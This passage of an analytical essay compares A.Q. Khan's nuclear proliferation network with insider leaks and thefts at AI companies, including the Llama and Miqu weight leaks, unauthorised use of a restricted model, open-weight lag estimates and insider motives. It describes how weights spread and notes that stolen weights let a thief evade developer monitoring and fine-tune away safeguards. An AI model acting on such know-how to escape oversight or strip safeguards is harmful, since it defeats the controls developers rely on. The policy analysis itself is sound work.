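Khan blamed his superiors in his 2003 letter to his wife. He wrote that an adviser to Bhutto had asked him to give Iran drawings and components, and that a general had taken $3 million from the North Koreans and asked him to supply them. Khan expected to become the scapegoat when he wrote the letter, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the other signs of official involvement.

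If Pakistan's leaders approved the exchange with North Korea, it was a secret trade between governments rather than a leak. That would clear Khan of acting without permission, but make it harder to argue that he chose on his own to oppose a monopoly. The Libyan sales look much more like a private business, because they ran through his foreign partners and brought in large sums.

### Libya's unfinished centrifuges

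Libya tried to build centrifuges with a foreign expert's help from the early 1980s until 1992, but never produced one that worked. Khan's network later sold it assembled P-1 centrifuges. Libya first successfully tested a single machine in October 2000, more than three years after the first ones arrived.

Enriching a useful amount of uranium takes many centrifuges linked in a cascade. Libya began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had not completed any by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya also said it had done no work with the bomb documents, and the IAEA concluded that the country could not have designed or manufactured the components of a weapon.

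Libya ordered a more complete enrichment system than it received. An expert quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations described the purchase as close to "turn-key", or ready to switch on. But the P-2 parts that began arriving in large quantities in December 2002 included none of the rotating parts, which are among the hardest to make. The network also sold Libya a precision workshop, but Libya still needed people who knew how to use it.

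Libya therefore illustrates that equipment is of little use without tacit knowledge, though its failure also had other causes. The embargo delayed it by several years, and it gave up before the deliveries were complete. Fitzpatrick told Congress in 2007 that Libya could possibly have had a bomb by then if it had continued. That seems very unlikely given what the inspectors reported a year later.

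### Iran's programme and the attacks on it

Iran had more engineers and more patience. The network's drawings and components let it skip many research steps, and it later made P-1 centrifuges itself. The network also influenced the layout of Iran's plants. The documents from 1987 included a plan for six cascades of 168 machines each, and Iran later built a pilot plant at Natanz for six cascades of 164.

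Iran's progress was still slow. Iranian scientists blamed the poor quality of Khan's components. By Iran's account, they met members of the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. Early in 2007, twenty years after the first deal, Iran had only about 370 centrifuges enriching uranium, and those ran intermittently. Pakistan, by contrast, had first enriched uranium little more than two years after Khan came home. War, sanctions and politics slowed Iran down, but Pakistan also had Khan and direct access to the best European suppliers.

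By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). No other country had enriched uranium to that level without building a bomb. Iran said it did not want nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had no credible sign of a coordinated programme to build them, though it and Western governments say Iran had one until 2003.

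Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. Both argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. Over twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. On 28 February 2026 the two countries again went to war with Iran and struck nuclear sites (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*). President Trump said that preventing an Iranian bomb was one of the main aims.

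In October 2026, seven months into the war, Vice-President Vance was still demanding that Iran make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity. Nobody was alleging at the time that Iran was enriching uranium, but the IAEA believed that a little over 200 kilograms of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent remained in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran would need few centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade.

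Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 attack. By mid-November 2026, it still had not let inspectors see the plant or return to the bombed sites. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Among Khan's customers, Iran is the clearest case of a country whose progress towards a bomb provoked a preventive war. His sales helped Iran get close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies, but it had no bomb to deter them. The sales were only one cause of the war. Iran had begun exploring centrifuges in 1985, before its first known deal with Khan, and its hostility towards Israel and the United States had nothing to do with him. After two attacks, it is still unclear whether Iran will build a weapon.

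### North Korea's other route to the bomb

North Korea already knew how to make plutonium. It had frozen that work in 1994 under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States, and enrichment offered another way to get fissile material. Khan supplied too few centrifuges to make a bomb's worth of uranium, but engineers could copy them. In April 2003 the authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal carrying 22 tonnes of German aluminium tubes for North Korea. The tubes seem to have been part of an order for 200 tonnes, enough for at least 3,500 centrifuges.

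Khan's help may have had its main early effect on North Korea's plutonium programme. When Washington confronted North Korea about enrichment, the Agreed Framework collapsed and North Korea resumed the plutonium programme. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and did not need Khan's centrifuges to make it. Fitzpatrick says that Khan's transfer of enrichment technology precipitated all this, which gives the transfer a great deal of weight, since both governments chose how to respond.

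The centrifuges Khan supplied to North Korea mattered later. In 2010 the country showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant that its staff said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Unlike Libya, North Korea had an established nuclear industry, and Khan had provided coaching as well as machines.

### Why the spread did not stop with Pakistan

An insider who wants only a balance of power can decide when to stop leaking, but cannot control what the recipient does next. The recipient gets the technology without adopting the insider's reasons for limiting it. Khan was first the insider who took the designs from Europe and then the head of the laboratory that received them, and even he kept spreading the technology after Pakistan had what it needed.

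Khan's success made further leaks easier, because Pakistan's government rewarded him with freedom from supervision and his work left him with spare machines and experienced suppliers. The bomb design also went from China to Pakistan and then to Libya. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, notes that every country with nuclear weapons has used technology from elsewhere, so Pakistan was unusual mainly in how much it passed on and how many customers it had.

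Some of the buyers may have become suppliers too. In 2004 investigators found evidence, which remained inconclusive, that the uranium gas Libya received in 2001 had come from North Korea. By 2007 Iran had built a purchasing network at least as large as Khan's. Iran's network was buying for Iran's own program, but Khan's had also started by buying for Pakistan's.

Closing the network did not recover what it had distributed. Of some 40 people publicly identified as having worked with Khan, only a handful were in prison in 2007. The IAEA also found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was stored electronically. Some of the documents held by network members were more up to date than a related one found in Iran. Inspectors had put Libya's bomb documents under seal outside the country, but they could not tell how many copies of the electronic files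 existed.

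## The Llama and Miqu model leaks

Khan's customers had to build factories around his drawings, but anyone with suitable chips can run an AI model from a copy of its weights. The weights of Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, and those of a model from the French company Mistral, which became known as Miqu, leaked in 2024. Both leaks probably came from people the companies didn't employ but had trusted with copies, so those people count as insiders.

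### How Llama reached the public

Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023. It came in several sizes, and Willison (2023) quoted the developers' finding that a version a tenth the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 beat it on most tests. Meta did not publish the weights, but it gave them to so many researchers that they were unlikely to stay private. Researchers had to apply through an online form, and the licence prohibited commercial use. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests.

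About a week later, on 2 or 3 March, a user called "llamanon" posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*, the post appeared in a thread where people tested chatbots for role-play. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing large files in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to each other. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

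Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts online as shawwn, described the next few hours in an interview with The Verge on 6 March. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. He used it to download the model in about half an hour and told everyone about it. Meta disabled the link less than two hours later, at around two in the morning. Presser then took 90 minutes to put a complete copy online on another company's servers.

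Meta sent takedown requests, including one to the code-hosting site GitHub on copyright grounds. These could remove particular online copies but not the ones people had already downloaded.

At first many of those people thought the model was bad. Presser traced this to Meta's sample code, whose default settings made the output too random and let the model repeat itself endlessly. After changing them, he judged Llama very close to GPT-3. He called this "specialized knowledge", and it was a modest kind of tacit knowledge, since few people knew which settings mattered. But one experienced person worked it out within days, and everyone else could copy his code. By 12 March someone had Llama running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, according to Willison's *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (2023).

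### What the people who spread Llama wanted

The leaker is unknown. Presser doubted that it was a Meta employee, because the link in the torrent was of the kind Meta sent to outside researchers. He thought Meta could easily match the link to a name, but Meta has not publicly named anyone. The approved applicant may not have been llamanon, since they could have passed the link to a friend. A Meta spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but did not say whether anyone had lied to get approval.

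The 4chan thread suggests that llamanon wanted people to play with the model. Llamanon also included a private download link in the torrent, apparently by accident, which suggests haste more than a carefully planned political act. Both clues are weak evidence of motive, because someone with strong views about corporate power could also be careless and enjoy role-play.

Soon after the leak, somebody proposed adding the torrent link to Llama's official GitHub page, beside Meta's application form. The proposal was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Tech Newsday read this as a dig at the application process, and Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* also described it as mockery. The process was easy to mock because Meta had described the restricted release as "further democratizing access" to AI research, as CyberScoop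 reported. The joke shows irritation at having to ask permission, but it is not evidence that anyone feared what Meta might do with sole possession of the model.

Presser gave more reasons than anyone else who spread the files. He said that on that night he was impatient with the slow download, found the plan "too enticing" to resist, and was gratified to see his announcement spread, all of which can be explained by convenience, mischief and status.

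He also believed in open access. He had earlier helped start EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and he said that Meta had, "very fortunately for the world", sent a link to someone who leaked it. He predicted that people would soon have a ChatGPT-like assistant on their own laptops and that "it'll be all yours, rather than one company's". He expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one.

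This is the clearest statement about corporate control from anyone involved, and supporters of open models still make a similar argument about concentrated power in the AI industry. But Presser was describing the kind of assistant he wanted, not explaining why he had copied the files. He also helped distribute the model only after it had leaked, so his views can't be taken as those of the insider who first broke Meta's terms.

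Llama was also an odd model to leak for someone who wanted to end a monopoly. Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the previous November and would release the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak. The leak gave everyone a model that roughly matched GPT-3, which was almost three years old. It weakened Meta's control of Llama but didn't affect OpenAI's control of its own models.

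### Miqu and the over-enthusiastic customer

In late January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared online. The Decoder reported that an anonymous user posted a link to the files on 4chan the same day. Early testers found the model as good as or better than Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had openly released, and on one test it beat every model except GPT-4. VentureBeat reported that some people wondered whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company often released models online with little explanation.

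On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave a different explanation in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking an old model. The file was a compressed copy that stored the weights less precisely, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

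Mensch's phrase is the only public evidence of the employee's motive. It suggests excitement about a good model, but Mensch did not name the employee or say how he knew what they felt. He also had a commercial reason to make the leak sound harmless, since customers might worry about a company that could not protect its models. The employee might have had strong views about openness, but no public evidence shows this.

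An ideological motive would be hard to explain in any case, because Mistral already gave away capable models, and Mensch said the company had distributed the leaked one "quite openly" too. The model the employee leaked was slightly better than what anyone could already download legally.

### Whether the leak led Meta to release Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the Llama leak, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the time. The timing alone does not show that the leak forced Meta to release it.

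But people at Meta had wanted an open release before the leak. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, had long argued that publishing the company's code would attract outside developers and help it catch up. The Times reported that his team in Paris had nearly finished the model that became Llama and wanted to release it openly, but Meta's legal and policy staff objected. They feared that people would misuse the model and that Meta would take the blame. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg that an open release could attract regulators. The release to approved researchers fell between what the two sides wanted.

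The leak then brought some of the trouble the lawyers had predicted. Stanford researchers showed that the model could easily produce racist material. On 6 June Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg, calling Meta's approach risky and comparing it unfavourably with ChatGPT. Meta still released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter, although the leak and the reaction to it, on their own, might well have made the company more secretive.

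The leak may still have helped LeCun's side. It showed how quickly volunteers would improve a model they could download, and it weakened the case for secrecy because Meta had lost control of the first Llama without disaster. Both effects are plausible, but the Times's account does not attribute the decision to them. Fortune (2023) also reported that Meta said soon after the leak that it would continue its open research.

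Other developers were also publishing weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Falcon-40B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi released openly in May 2023, and a model that the American company MosaicML released openly in June. Meta would therefore have faced pressure to open its models even if llamanon had never posted. The leak probably made the release of Llama 2 a little easier or earlier, but there is no good evidence that it caused the release.

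Stanford's Alpaca shows why permission mattered even after the weights were public. Researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Llama, or training it further, to follow instructions. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so a university could afford it. But they withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. In *Runaway LLaMA*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called it ironic that bad actors would use the leak while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

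The university team that built Alpaca could probably have done so without the leak, although Alpaca is often counted among the leak's effects. Meta's form for requesting the weights was meant for such applicants. Businesses that wanted to build products were worse off, because the leak gave them the weights but no legal right to use them commercially. Willison expected Llama to prove that such models could run on home computers, but he didn't expect people to keep building with it unless Meta relaxed its terms. Meta relaxed them with Llama 2.

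### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, now include some of the world's most capable systems. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work whose tasks are secret. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, leads the open-weight models. Other open-weight models include GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

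Researchers usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first matched the best open-weight model on a given date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a combined score from many tests. Epoch AI also combined many tests, but averaged the lag over five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models could complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later estimate for hacking.

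| Ability | Measured by | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The general estimates of the lag are probably too low. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer clearly better, and a stricter rule would raise its average from four months to six. It also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Kimi K3's result on office work is an exception. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that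 the model scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government assessment of its hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. Every estimate also leaves out closed models that companies have built but not released.

The lag also changes whenever someone releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, simply because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind at release.

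### Comparing leaks with deliberate releases

Deliberate releases have done more than these two leaks to put capable models in public hands. Without those releases, the first Llama would be the only model described here that the public has. Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek's models and Ergo would be unavailable, and so would Miqu, because Mistral built it from Llama 2.

It is less clear that deliberate releases have narrowed the gap. Epoch found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than its figure for 2026. AISI did find that the lag in hacking ability had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a breakthrough by a closed developer, and find that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. They measure how quickly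 open models match the first closed model of an era, while Epoch measures the distance to a moving frontier, so both could be right. Open releases have at least kept pace with very fast progress.

Before publishing their weights, though, Moonshot and its rivals had to train models nearly as capable as the closed ones, with much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two of the leading Chinese developers combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues think that developers who are behind catch up partly by working out what the leaders did and partly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company can do both without the leader's weights.

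Companies that publish weights also have commercial reasons to do so. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own computers, and so spread it further than Moonshot could alone. Companies pursuing their own interests have therefore done more to make powerful AI widely available than any known leaker has.

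The two leaks are a poor guide to the effects of a more serious leak, because neither involved the best model of its day. If someone published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison in December 2026, there would be no gap between public weights and the best released model until a closed developer released a better one.

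## What insiders at AI companies have taken, and why

A Google engineer copied chip secrets, an Anthropic contractor helped outsiders use a restricted model, and prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in a meeting room. None of the three is known to have taken a leading model's weights or claimed to be acting against a monopoly.

### Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the supercomputers Google uses to train and run large AI models, including the custom chips, the network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Reuters reported that Google had meant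 some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

Around June 2022, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names the company as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was founding his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. In December 2023 he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

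In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

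The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing against his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had given it seed money, and on three related companies.

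One thing Ding wrote does sound like an argument for parity. In a late 2023 application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, he said he planned to help China reach computing power "on par with the international level". He wrote this before prosecutors charged him, but he had begun taking documents more than a year earlier, had a company to fund, and was writing to officials who wanted to hear it.

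Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier ruling reported by PYMNTS, Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself.

Ding's conduct fits that reading. He kept the documents for his own venture, and Judge Chhabria saw no sign that he intended to give them to anyone in the Chinese government. Someone who wanted to end an American lead would have had more reason to give them to China's strongest developers. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors proved that Ding took the documents and promised investors a copy of Google's machine, but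 he was still far from building one.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025.

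The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. According to the criminal complaint, as Tucker (2026) describes it in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, though he wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder.

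FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. He faces a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a much narrower accusation than spying for a foreign state. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to place more recorders around the building.

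The complaint does not explain what Alfozan wanted the recordings for. In a court filing asking a judge to keep him in custody, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia. According to the filing, this person wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", apparently in agreement. WIRED reported the filing, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) summarised it. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

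National loyalty and the prospect of a good job are both possible motives. But prosecutors produced these messages to show that Alfozan might flee, and many engineers hear from people at home who would like them back. On 19 October the judge agreed that he was a flight risk and ordered him held without bail (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). By 25 November he was out on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Alfozan planted the recorder.

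### The contractor and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could strengthen their systems first. A few people in a private chat group on Discord were using the model on the day it was announced.

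*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the group's method, drawing on a Bloomberg report. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

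The group reportedly used the model but did not copy its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. Anthropic could therefore cut off their access, whereas Meta could not retrieve Llama from the people who had downloaded it. The contractor's motive is unknown. The group had kept using Mythos but had not attacked anyone with it, which looks more like curiosity than a political motive. People who wanted to break Anthropic's monopoly on the model would presumably have tried to give more people access.

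### Sorting the cases by motive

The Llama and Miqu leaks belong in the same tally.

| Insider | What the insider did | Likeliest motive | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved Llama user, 2023 | Leaked the weights or passed them to the leaker | Unknown, perhaps play | Clues in an anonymous thread |
| Employee of a Mistral customer, 2024 | Leaked an old model | Enthusiasm | A remark by Mistral's chief executive |
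| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Copied Google's chip and software documents | Money | A trial and the judge's ruling |
| Anthropic contractor, 2026 | Helped outsiders use Mythos | Unknown, perhaps curiosity | The group's conduct |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, 2026 | Allegedly hid a recorder | Unknown | Disputed allegations about Saudi ties |

Other cases are also commercial. Anthony Levandowski took secrets from Google's self-driving car project before Uber recruited him in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (Fortune, 2020). President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions two hardware cases. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China. The accusations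 in both hardware cases are about moving equipment rather than revealing how to make it.

None of these people is known to have claimed to be acting for a balance of power, so that motive is possible at AI companies but not an observed pattern.

The tally is too small and uncertain to show that no insider acted to prevent a monopoly. Only Ding's reasons have been tested at trial, and the judge ruled on what prosecutors could prove, not on what Ding felt. The tally also includes only people who were noticed. Ding pitched investors on his ability to copy Google, which made him more likely to be caught. An engineer who quietly gave files to one rival and stayed in the job might never be noticed. The public did not learn of Hall's spying for half a century.

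David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could reach Mythos, China already had. He was guessing, and nobody can count the thefts that companies have missed. But if an insider had published a leading model's weights to end a monopoly, people would have noticed the model, and the leaker would have had every reason to explain why. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how rare public leaks meant to balance power have been than of how common secret ones are.

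### Where a wish for balance could come from

Some programmers believe that anyone should be able to inspect and use software. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests this belief could motivate future AI spies because it is much more common among programmers than in the general population. It overlaps with a wish to balance power among rivals, but someone who objects to secrecy in software would object to it at the weakest company too, and would want publication even if several rivals were already equally advanced.

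National loyalty is a more familiar motive, since it motivated Khan. It gives an engineer no reason to stop leaking once the home country has caught up. The essay points out that private companies have nothing like the government's security clearances for detecting such loyalty, and that a state might also force its citizens to help. But suspecting people because of their nationality has a poor record. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

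Fear of what one company might do with its models is closer to what Hall described in 1944, and there have been more reasons for it since late 2026. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One debate is about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared they would put profit first.

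An employee who accepted all this could conclude that a few executives were about to have sole use of the most powerful technology in the world. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, has publicly made the political half of that argument. He thinks the great danger is that a few chief executives, whom nobody chose for the task, are "making hard choices for humanity at large".

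In the same post, Sanfilippo treats leaking as the main risk, not the answer, because a closed model is only a few terabytes of data and leaking it takes just "a single person with access and the wrong goals". His remedy is an international safety organisation that governments recognise. He may make the theft sound too easy, since someone can have access to a model without having access to its weights. But he is right that one person could be enough. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

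The reports of powerful internal models also give a strong reason not to leak the models. The employees mainly worried that the companies could not reliably control them, and some wanted training to stop altogether. Anyone who shares that worry should be even more worried about a second group running the same model with less experience of it. The argument for balance appeals most to people who fear the executives more than the model. Hall could make that argument more easily because he feared American power and did not have to worry that the bomb might act on its own.

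Employees with such fears can also act on them in other ways. Mills's sources revealed that the models existed and were hard to control, but did not give anyone the means to run one. At Los Alamos, too, most of the scientists who disliked keeping secrets from Moscow never passed on a document.

### What the atomic spies risked and what AI insiders risk

Fuchs received fourteen years in prison and Nunn May ten. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that such penalties deterred people motivated by self-interest and left mostly those willing to accept the danger for a cause. Thieves at private companies risk less and may gain more, so the essay predicts that money will be a stronger motive in AI than it was at Los Alamos.

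Ding fits that prediction. He faced up to ten years on each theft count and fifteen on each espionage count, but received less than one year in total. He could have become rich if his company had succeeded. By contrast, the KGB paid the atomic spies partly to control them. Fuchs told his courier that he accepted money to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the KGB used payment to bind its sources. Taking money made it harder for a volunteer to claim innocent intentions and more dangerous to confess.

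Lighter penalties should also deter fewer idealists, though the essay does not discuss this. A physicist who wanted to break the American monopoly had to be ready to risk his life, at least after the law changed in 1946. An AI engineer with the same aim might consider a sentence like Ding's bearable. The number of leakers who act on principle could therefore rise along with the share who act for money.

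Ding's sentence is an unreliable guide, though, because he took documents about infrastructure to help a start-up, and the government could not prove a link to a foreign state. Someone who knowingly gave a leading model's weights to a foreign government would give prosecutors the evidence they lacked against Ding, and each economic espionage count would again carry up to fifteen years. After Alfozan's arrest, the FBI's director called protecting this technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

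## Whether leaked model weights would create a balance between AI powers

No insider is known to have given a leading model's weights to a rival power, so any prediction of the effects has to be based on what the leaked weights contain, how fast each side is progressing and what each would do next. A leak would probably make the two sides' best models equal for a time, but the sides would still be unequal in compute, the chips and electricity that run those models and train better ones.

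### What the weights contain

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the results of the most expensive work in AI. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the director of a research centre at the American think tank RAND. Nevo says a thief gets the benefit of the developer's chips, training data and technical improvements without paying for any of them. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, while running a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.

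Leaked weights are much less helpful to someone who wants to build the next model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture (how its parts connect) but little about how the developer trained it. However, a model trained on the company's internal documents might repeat some of their contents, and anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken other secrets too. An insider could easily leak training code and notes on methods along with the weights.

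The value of those extra secrets depends on where progress comes from. If it comes mostly from training larger models on more chips, a stolen idea helps little, as Guive Assadi points out in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. If it comes from a few insights, a short memo describing them could be worth more than the weights. Some of a leading laboratory's knowledge is tacit, such as its researchers' sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and Assadi thinks spies would struggle to pass that on.

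The Soviet Union could use a leaked bomb design because it had good physicists, whereas Libya received far more complete help and could not use it. China's AI developers are more like the Soviet physicists, and their main shortage is chips.

A transcript of remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, circulated in July 2026. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, he said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8 per cent. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also gives the figure of 16,000, though it may come from the same remarks.

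Leaked weights would spare DeepSeek one training run. It would still need chips to run the leaked model, and it would need chips it doesn't have to train a successor. Two powers with the same weights are not equally strong if one can run many more copies of the model. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to give a single project, an automated research "intern", about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total.

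### How long the gap would stay closed

Suppose AI capability can be measured in units. The leader gains 12 units a year, the follower gains 8, and the leader is 8 units ahead. A leak then closes the gap. If both sides keep their old pace, the gap grows by 4 units a year and is back to 8 after two years. If the leaked model speeds up the follower's own research, so that it gains 10 units a year, the gap grows by only 2 units a year and takes four years to return to 8.

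| Years after the leak | Gap with no leak | Gap if the follower still gains 8 a year | Gap if the follower gains 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |

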